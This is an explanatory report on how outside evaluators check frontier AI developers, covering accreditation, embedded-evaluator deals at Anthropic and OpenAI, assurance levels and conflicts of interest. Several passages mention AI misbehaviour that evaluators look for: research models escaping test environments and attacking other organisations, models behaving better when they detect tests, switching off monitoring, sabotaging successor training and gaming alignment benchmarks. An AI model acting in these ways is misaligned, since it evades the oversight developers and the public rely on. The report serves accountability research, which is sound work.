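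A law on advanced AI could avoid part of this by using a fact that outsiders can check to define who is covered. Illinois, for example, included a revenue threshold in its audit requirement. The scope of each audit would still be a problem, because a developer could meet its duty with a shallow review and announce it in the same words as a deep one. Brundage and colleagues want graded AI Assurance Levels partly for this reason.

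### How to check a claimed accreditation

Checking usually takes less than half an hour and requires no technical knowledge.

1. **Get the exact claim.** Ask for the evaluator's legal name, the standard, the accreditation body and the accreditation number. Be wary of "ISO-accredited", since ISO accredits nobody, and of "certified" when the standard isn't named.
2. **Look up the evaluator on the accreditation body's own website.** UKAS, ANAB and A2LA all have public directories. A logo on the evaluator's site proves nothing. If the accreditation body is unfamiliar, check that it belongs to the international recognition agreements, because in many countries anyone can set up an organisation and call it an accreditor.
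3. **Read the scope.** The directory entry normally links to a document that lists each activity. A firm with accreditation to audit AI management systems may have none for testing models, and a cybersecurity laboratory may have none for biology. If the test in the news story isn't on the list, the accreditation doesn't cover it.
4. **Check the dates and the status.** Accreditation bodies can suspend an evaluator or remove part of its scope, and an old PDF won't show this.
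5. **Match the accreditation to the report.** Accredited laboratories can also do unaccredited work, as long as they don't present it as accredited. Look for the symbol, and for notes that exclude particular results.
6. **If the company itself holds a certificate, ask for that too.** It should state which products, offices and activities the auditor covered. IAF CertSearch, an international database, lists many accredited management-system certificates.

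Lack of accreditation is weak evidence against an AI evaluator, because few accreditation schemes exist for the kinds of tests that make the news. A false or exaggerated claim of accreditation is much stronger evidence, since it suggests the evaluator is careless or dishonest about something easy to check.

A reporter might receive a press release that calls Model X "independently certified as safe", and find that an accredited firm audited the developer's management system in March. The reporter could accurately write that the auditors found the company's procedures for managing AI risk met an international standard at that time. If the release cites no other evidence, the reporter still doesn't know whether anyone outside the company has tested the model.

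## Relying on experts with deep access to the companies

Even an accredited evaluator with excellent methods can learn little about a model if its developer provides only the finished product. Supporters of deep access argue that the most important questions are about what happens inside the company: how it trained the model, what the model did when employees used it, and what its unreleased models can do. They want skilled outsiders to examine all this and report to everyone else.

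Recent incidents support the case for relying on experts with deep access. Holz notes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

### What a test of the finished model can miss

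Outside evaluators have often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of a model that the company is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on things that testing the model doesn't reveal, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs and how staff respond to an alarm.

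Apollo Research had also argued in May that models may recognise tests and behave better in them, so evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them inspect a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

Internal records can reveal rare behavior that an outsider's tests might miss. Suppose Model X tries to switch off its monitoring once in every 10,000 jobs. An outsider who gives it 1,000 jobs has about a 10% chance of seeing this happen. An embedded evaluator who can search the records of 100,000 jobs that employees gave the model should find about ten cases. The model also had less reason to think those jobs were tests.

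Most evaluators have had much less access than this. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outsiders often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

The companies have their own reason for admitting evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this information and publish their conclusions about the risks. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a private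 version of the report and much other non-public data. It agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a judgement that a reader of the public report would have struggled to reach.

### How much deception an auditor can rule out

An embedded evaluator still depends on the company for most of what it sees. In the Model X example, if the developer chose which 100,000 records to hand over, it could leave out the ten that mattered. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on how much an audit depends on the company's honesty. The third column below applies them to a hypothetical case where Model X's developer wants to hide those ten incidents.

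| Level | What the auditor does | What the developer could still conceal | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly examines a particular system, and relies heavily on information from the company | The incidents, by leaving them out of the records it supplies | The best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The incidents, if it kept them out of every record the auditor compares | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
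| AAL-3 | Takes fewer things on trust, and examines the full range of relevant systems and processes | Less, but the auditor still can't exclude a serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies enough to rule out any deception that would materially change the conclusions | Only things too minor to matter | Not yet feasible |

A level describes the audit, not the model's safety, so an AAL-2 audit could find a model dangerous and a model approved at AAL-1 could be perfectly safe. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for advanced AI in general, so even an audit that follows their advice may accept many of the developer's claims without checking them. The two highest levels need technology and working arrangements that nobody has yet developed.

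They also want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, a finding from a March audit of Model X might depend on the company running the model only on monitored computers. If an engineering team got an exemption in May, the finding would no longer apply, even though the report would look the same.

### What the companies promised in September

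In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that the company would give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

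Gyges rejects the comparison, partly because METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. This difference is important because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their findings, but an AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can end the arrangement, though doing so would bring bad publicity.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR. Later that month OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors, summarised in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a given activity is safe enough, and to check whether staff had followed the conditions in them. Assessors would also look for training methods that reward deception, and attack the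 safeguards with partial knowledge of how they work ("grey box" access). OpenAI would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator that would soon sign an agreement with OpenAI. They welcomed the pledges and set out five conditions:

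- The evaluator is independent of the company, has full editorial control, and accepts no payment that depends on its findings.
- The company admits several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are time-limited and protect only specific interests, such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
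- The company can't punish an unflattering report with a lawsuit, and the evaluator's funding would survive one.
- Evaluators have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. The exception is sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Several of these conditions would matter only after a dispute. An evaluator might have excellent access for months and not learn that it lacks protection until it writes something the company strongly objects to.

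### What the agreements allow

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun work with employee-like access. It admitted six of them and gave them equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team can, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

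OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of these arrangements differ. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with two of OpenAI's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Six Apollo staff | Transluce staff approved by OpenAI |
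| How long | "Ongoing", in Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they see | Internal tools and systems, almost as Anthropic's own risk team does | At first, selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and some researchers | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many past transcripts and safety case documents |
| What they publish | The results of METR's risk assessments | Two reports | One report, with results for released models only |
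| What the company can redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, on request, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is about whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. The team will examine whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they have happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them.

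METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, which let METR set its own priorities, test copies of the model from different points in the run and read monitoring records.

Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it probably should not count as an independent assessment of OpenAI, which would leave three such assessments instead of four.

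Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it and its staff accept no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and office space. METR says it likewise accepts free tokens from AI companies but no funding.

**Disputes.** Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Committee will also receive the unredacted findings, so it could notice if a redaction hides something important, though the public would have to rely on it to act. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

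**Cooling-off periods** limit how soon someone can move between an evaluator and the company it examines. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions, since an evaluator who hopes for a job at OpenAI has a reason to judge it leniently. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. Transluce's list of terms mentions only that OpenAI can screen the embedded staff for conflicts of interest.

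**Conversations with employees.** Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the records or ask OpenAI for a statement. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is partly justified because the engineer might be wrong, but it gives OpenAI a say over some of the most useful evidence.

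Anthropic and OpenAI both allow themselves wider redactions than the open letter's signatories wanted. For METR's review of the August risk report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and OpenAI's agreement with Transluce has similar wording. In an assessment based on deep access, that could cover almost all the evidence. As a partial remedy, METR, Apollo and Transluce can all disclose when redactions affected their conclusions, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI also prevents Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models, which outsiders have no other way to learn about.

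Transluce's six-week review of selected material looks like AAL-1 as Brundage and colleagues define it. METR's arrangement at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, because METR sees much more and can examine the company's practices as well as its models.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme falls far short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about a manager might reasonably keep quiet.

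Von Arx also pointed out that none of the assessors can read employees' messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. Formal documents usually record what a company decided, while messages can show who objected and what worried them. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots."

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

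These replies are reasonable defences of a pilot, but they don't show that OpenAI kept its promise. Transluce, which has a strong incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI, says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. The accord requires only an outside auditor or evaluator, so the programme could plausibly satisfy it and still fall well short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz is still glad that OpenAI voluntarily brought in credible evaluators.

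Limited access to a company weakens an evaluator's conclusion that nothing is wrong more than it weakens the discovery of a problem. If METR finds misbehaviour in OpenAI's training run, the finding holds even if METR couldn't read the company's Slack messages. But if METR finds nothing, it may have missed a problem that it could have found by talking to an employee or reading an old message.

### When developers think outsiders help

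The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes three uses for outside assessment in a report on its members' practices. Outsiders can confirm the company's own work, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the company lacks. The Forum expects outside assessment to be most useful when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability or when the company relies on a new kind of safeguard. For a model far below that level, a limited check of the company's work may be enough.

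The Forum describes what each kind of confirmation misses. An assessor who reruns tests can catch mistakes in how the company ran them, but this is expensive and may require secret software. An assessor who reviews the methods may notice that a hacking test only measures skill at puzzles, but won't notice that someone ran it incorrectly. An assessor who reviews the company's whole safety argument can find gaps in the logic, but sees only how the safeguards should work on paper, which may differ from how they work under stress. A company could therefore commission an honest review that doesn't address the most worrying question.

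The open letter's signatories want every leading developer to embed evaluators. The Forum wants outside assessment only "where appropriate", with developers choosing its timing and depth. The Forum fairly points out that few organisations can do this work, and that using them on low-risk models would waste their time. But the company would then often decide how close its own model is to a threshold, which is one of the things an outsider should check.

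### Why access isn't evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states its central point in its title and asks how to ensure that evaluators' access produces useful results. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Suppose two evaluators examine Model X. The first has an employee badge, reads every internal message for six months and reports that nothing seemed worrying. The second sees only a random sample of 100,000 job records from the model's internal use. It plants 50 fake cases of sabotage among them to test its search method, which finds 45 of the fakes and no real cases. If real sabotage is as easy to spot as the planted kind, the second evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the model attempts sabotage in fewer than about 1 in 30,000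 jobs.

The second evaluator had far less access but made a claim that others can examine and criticise, for example by asking whether the planted cases were too obvious or whether the sample was random. The first evaluator's claim that "nothing seemed worrying" is much harder to check. The first evaluator might still have learned something important that the records didn't contain, so ideally an evaluator would have both the access and the measurement.

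Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for finding out whether increasingly powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Models may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught them to game the benchmarks. Companies also rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. An embedded evaluator may therefore have to rely on judgement even with full access, and Cotra doubts that the field can develop safety standards from judgements outsiders can't inspect.

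Transluce doesn't present embedded assessment as a substitute for public transparency and other oversight. Deep access is most useful for answering specific, checkable questions, such as whether the monitors covered every internal use of a model or whether a training run rewarded deception. It provides weaker support for a broad verdict that a company is safe.

### What to ask about an evaluator's access

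An embedded evaluator should answer these questions near the beginning of its report. If it doesn't, it may have published the terms separately, as Transluce did before its pilot began.

- Which models did the evaluator examine, and did they include unreleased ones?
- Did it see how the company trained and used them, or only the finished product?
- Who chose the records? A random sample, or a search by the evaluator, is much better evidence than a selection by the company.
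- Could it speak privately to any employee, and could it publish what it heard?
- How long did it have, and when did its access end?
- What did it ask for and not get? "We requested the incident log and the company declined" is often more informative than a page of general caveats.
- Who paid for staff, computing and travel, and can the evaluator's staff take jobs at the company the following month?
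- What could the company redact, who settled disagreements, and did any redaction affect the conclusions?
- Could the company have ended the assessment without the public finding out? METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that METR offered participating companies a "silent exit option", partly to protect its working relationships with them.

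## Whether ties to the companies disqualify an evaluator

An evaluator who needs a company's permission for future access has a reason not to offend it. Critics think this is one of several ties that make it misleading to call today's evaluators "independent", and they have examined the evaluators' donors, staff lists and friendships to support this view.

The widest of these surveys, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), traces the connections between AI companies, charities and the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which help start evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried that AI could destroy humanity. Staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators.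 Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR, and now runs an evaluator called Guidelight. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, the charity was "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluator was "Cleaner Futures". Few people would think that a charity in the middle made the evaluator independent.

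Gyges makes a narrower and angrier case about METR and Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of nonprofit work on AI, and its main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR split off from. METR also recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme had money from Coefficient Giving. Gyges suspects everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

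METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the same rules.

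The critics' best evidence also comes from METR, which wrote in its Frontier Risk Report that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this influenced how it ran the assessment. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator with no ties might also have dropped claims it couldn't defend. But a reader choosing between AI companies would have wanted the comparisons.

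Neither critic shows that any particular finding was false. Bak-Coleman says the problem lies in the structure and in whether the public could reasonably see such evaluators as legitimate. Whether the ties changed an evaluator's findings is a separate question. A legislator deciding who should hold official powers has to answer both questions, while a reporter writing up a finding mostly needs to know how likely it is that the ties changed it.

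### What AEF-1 requires

The evaluators' main answer to such criticism is AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025. Staff at METR (METR, 2025) and SecureBio also contributed, so some of the evaluators who have to meet the standard helped write it.

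AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have three main parts. The company whose model is being evaluated must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. For each evaluation, it must also clearly disclose potential conflicts, using a checklist of specific questions, such as whether any of its staff also work for the company or its direct competitors. Apart from outright control, AEF-1 deals with most ties by requiring evaluators to disclose them, so an evaluator with many ties can comply by listing them all.

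AEF-1 also covers access, control of the analysis, and transparency, and SecureBio has published an account of how it applies these parts. It asks for a version of the model close to the one customers will use, and for another without safety filters or safety training. In its public reports, it discloses which versions it received and says so if its access was too limited for a sound assessment. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls its own write-up. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but may not remove a result for being unfavourable. If SecureBio withholds something, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects the conclusions.

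These rules are useful, and some protect readers even from an evaluator with strong ties. For example, a reader who knows that SecureBio never received the unfiltered model can discount a reassuring result without knowing anything about its donors.

### The alleged loopholes

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) calls AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules "Swiss cheese". AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the conflict policy that many medical journals follow is about one page. Nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI, although medicine has a large literature on conflicts of interest.

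No specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of the ties in a hypothetical case from Bak-Coleman. In it, a brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluator funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

The word "specific" matters because the standard also has a general rule that evaluators should disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. An honest brother would report the job offer under that rule, but a dishonest one could truthfully answer "no" to the question about employment and submit a checklist that shows no conflicts.

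**Job offers and former jobs.** The checklist question covers only staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a competitor, so it misses people who left last month, have just finished a consulting contract or are about to be hired. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, a person who worked on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman learned about the talks from METR's own disclosures in the same report, so METR told its readers more than the question required.

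The other two examples involve former jobs. One researcher had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks, and OpenAI lists them as a contributor to its report on GPT-4o. They later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that covered GPT-4o. A METR employee who had recently left OpenAI worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. An evaluator has less to gain from being lenient toward a former employer than toward a prospective one, unless they kept shares. But someone who helped a developer assess a model's risks may be reluctant to find that the developer missed something.

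**Control by a competitor.** AEF-1 rules out control by the company under evaluation but not expressly by its rivals, so Anthropic could in principle control an evaluator of OpenAI. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a tie to the maker of a competing drug or device as relevant. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and began work at OpenAI in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, so for now the problem is only in AEF-1's wording, which a few extra words would fix.

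**Family and friends.** AEF-1 covers shares held directly by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. American medical research has a rule of about the same scope. Under that rule, as set out in Berkeley Lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual*, researchers funded by the US Public Health Service must disclose their own significant financial interests and those of a spouse or registered partner and dependent children. Neither rule would cover the sister's shares in Bak-Coleman's story. UKRI, the main public funder of research in Britain, asks assessors to decline the job if they feel that their relationship with an applicant would make it difficult to be impartial. That could cover a close friend or a former colleague. The rule relies on the assessor's own judgement, but it requires them to consider whether the relationship would affect it.

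**Future access.** Disclosure forms can do little about an evaluator's hope of being invited back, because nobody has paid or promised anything and every evaluator that relies on voluntary access has the same hope. Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 can't solve this, but better drafting wouldn't solve it either. A solution would have to come from the contract, such as a fixed term that the company can't cut short, or from having someone other than the company pick the evaluator, as the proposed federal clearinghouse would.

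AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to find out whether their donors have investments in AI companies. Medical journals don't normally require this either. They ask who funded a study and leave readers to work out what the funder owns. That is fairly easy if the funder is a drug company, but much harder if it is a charity passing on a shareholder's money. When the tobacco company Philip Morris funded a foundation for a "smoke-free world" in 2017, the source of the money was widely known, and the World Health Organization refused to work with the foundation. A reader who sees "funded by RAND" would need several steps to trace the connection to Anthropic's investors.

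The gap over job offers is serious and easy to close. The one over competitors is also easy to close but has done no visible harm. The family rule is ordinary by medical standards. The remaining two matter more than these three, but they result from how the field gets its money and access, which a checklist can't change.

### What the evaluators say

METR has the fewest financial ties to the companies. It refuses funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the most advanced ones or at their direction. It names its main supporters, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

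METR describes the free tokens it gets from these companies as "significant". Gyges says METR could sell them for many millions of dollars but is far too professional to do so. It is fairer to think of the tokens as part of METR's access than as income, because an evaluator has to run a model to test it, and paying full price would only send donors' money to the developer. But the tokens METR uses for its other research save it money it would otherwise have to raise, and a company could stop supplying them. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, and a large supply of free tokens is hard to reconcile with operational independence.

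METR's conflict policy asks staff to write down every potential conflict in full, along with how the people concerned contributed to the assessment. Staff then consider whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust the assessment materially less after reading this account. Bak-Coleman quotes this test approvingly but thinks METR fails it. The test is good, but the METR staff who apply it know and like the people with the conflicts. Gyges suggests hiring an accounting firm to review METR's conflicts in public, which would at least have an outsider apply the test.

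Transluce takes more money from people in the industry and gives more exact figures. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from employees of Anthropic and 6% from employees of OpenAI, all as unrestricted donations from their own holdings. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves. Its policy allows it to sell evaluations to developers if it discloses the payment, but it had not done any paid evaluations by November 2026. It owns no shares in AI developers, gives no funder editorial control, and bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

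A third of its income is a lot for Transluce to lose, but it is less clear how the money might bias its current assignment at OpenAI. The donors from Anthropic work for OpenAI's closest rival, so any influence they had might make Transluce harder on OpenAI. They may also want strict scrutiny of the whole industry, including their own employer. The usual worry about funders' influence would apply if Transluce evaluated Anthropic and found nothing wrong. Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if they worked there when they gave, so the 32% would not include someone who left Anthropic with a fortune in shares and donated the next month.

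SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment, and it discloses in every public report whether they paid. It never accepts payment that depends on the results. It has also added several practices to AEF-1 that make bias or cheating easier to detect. It keeps some test questions private and compares a model's scores on the private and shared questions. It plants marker text in its tests so that it can recognise them if they leak. It gives developers only summary scores, which makes it hard for them to train towards particular questions. Where the results are fit to publish, SecureBio also issues its own report or statement alongside the company's, and corrects it if it later finds a mistake. Publishing separately is especially valuable when the company has paid, because readers can compare the two accounts.

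Evaluators and companies also argue that ties are unavoidable, because AI research has always been a small, close-knit field and people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to judging their models. This is largely true. A rule that excluded anyone who had ever worked at an AI company, or befriended or shared an office with its staff, would exclude most people who know how to look for sabotage in a training run. But the argument justifies friendships and old jobs better than it justifies job offers, shares or the right to edit a report. Even in a small field, an evaluator can ask a colleague who is negotiating for a job at Anthropic to work on something else for a month.

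### The dispute over the Hugging Face inquiry

METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, and its choice of investigator became part of the dispute. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Curi reports no evidence that the marriage affected the findings.

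Some White House officials and AI executives also think the existing safety and benchmarking groups are too close to the top companies. The alternatives discussed at the time had problems too. Elon Musk, for example, suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, but competitors have a strong incentive to find fault.

### What happened when Gujarat changed its auditors' incentives

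None of this shows whether ties change findings. The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Many factories there must hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year experiment with the regulator. They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half to come under new rules, while the others carried on as before. The new rules changed several things at once:

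- The factory no longer chose its auditor. The experimenters assigned one at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, so an unwelcome reading couldn't cost them the payment.
- Other technicians went back to a random sample of the factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to those of the technicians.

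Under the old system, the auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limits. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit, when the true figure was 59%. At least 52 of every 93 factories they passed were therefore over the limit. The audits were about as good as a coin toss at telling clean factories from dirty ones.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more accurately under the new rules, which suggests that the improvement came from changing the incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a typical factory from the middle of the old range to about the 42nd percentile, and the worst polluters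 made most of the cuts.

Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The fixed fee might have done little without the repeat measurements, or random assignment alone might have been enough. So it is risky to cite Gujarat in support of any single reform, such as a ban on payments from AI companies.

### Sponsored drug studies

Medicine has much more evidence, though most of it is observational. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, has compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Its review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) drew on 75 papers and found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If half of the other studies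 reported favourable results and half reached favourable conclusions, the figures for sponsored studies would be about 64% and 67%.

Sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of research quality, and were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. A reader who examined only the methods would have had no reason to distrust them. The difference may arise when a sponsor chooses a weak treatment for comparison, or when it decides which results to publish and how to describe them. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, which is hard to explain by companies choosing to study their more promising products.

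Personal ties seem to matter as well as sponsorship. Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues looked at 195 drug trials in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (2017). Results were positive in about 78% of the trials whose lead researchers had financial ties to the drug's maker, compared with 52% of the others. The association remained after adjusting for who had funded the trial. Here too, companies may have sought out researchers who were already working on promising drugs.

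Evidence on job offers comes from finance. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to join companies they had rated. Before they moved, the analysts gave their future employers higher ratings than other agencies did, but they didn't do this for the other companies they covered. An evaluator in job talks with Anthropic is in a closely similar position, except that an AI assessment has many contributors and no second agency publishes a comparable rating.

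### How far this carries over to AI evaluators

The Gujarat result applies most directly to commercial testers, whom the developer chooses and pays. It also applies to the many "independent audits" that proposed verification markets would create. Philanthropy-funded evaluators differ in an important way, because they don't lose a fee if they lose a company's goodwill.

But METR has adopted only one part of the Gujarat reforms. It takes no payment from the companies it examines, but Anthropic and OpenAI still decide whether to give it access, and no one routinely repeats its work. The repeat measurements may have mattered most in Gujarat. AI companies could arrange something similar by having two evaluators answer the same question independently, using the same records, and publish their findings before discussing them with each other. The open letter on embedded evaluators asks companies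 to admit several evaluators, but mainly to bring in different kinds of expertise.

The Gujarat auditors were also measuring something different. Each chimney had a true reading and a legal limit, and auditors could invent a number below that limit. Nobody has shown that METR, Transluce or SecureBio has invented a result. Their work involves many more judgements, about which incidents to mention, how worrying a pattern is and whether to argue over a deleted sentence. Ties to the companies could influence these judgements without anyone lying and without outsiders being able to tell. Cochrane's results are a better guide than Gujarat's because they concern people who mostly followed the rules and still reached different conclusions depending on who paid.

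Philanthropic money could also bias an evaluator in the opposite direction. Many donors give because they think AI is dangerous, and an organisation that repeatedly found no danger might have more trouble raising money. The drug studies don't show how large this effect is, because drug companies don't fund studies in the hope of finding that their products are harmful.

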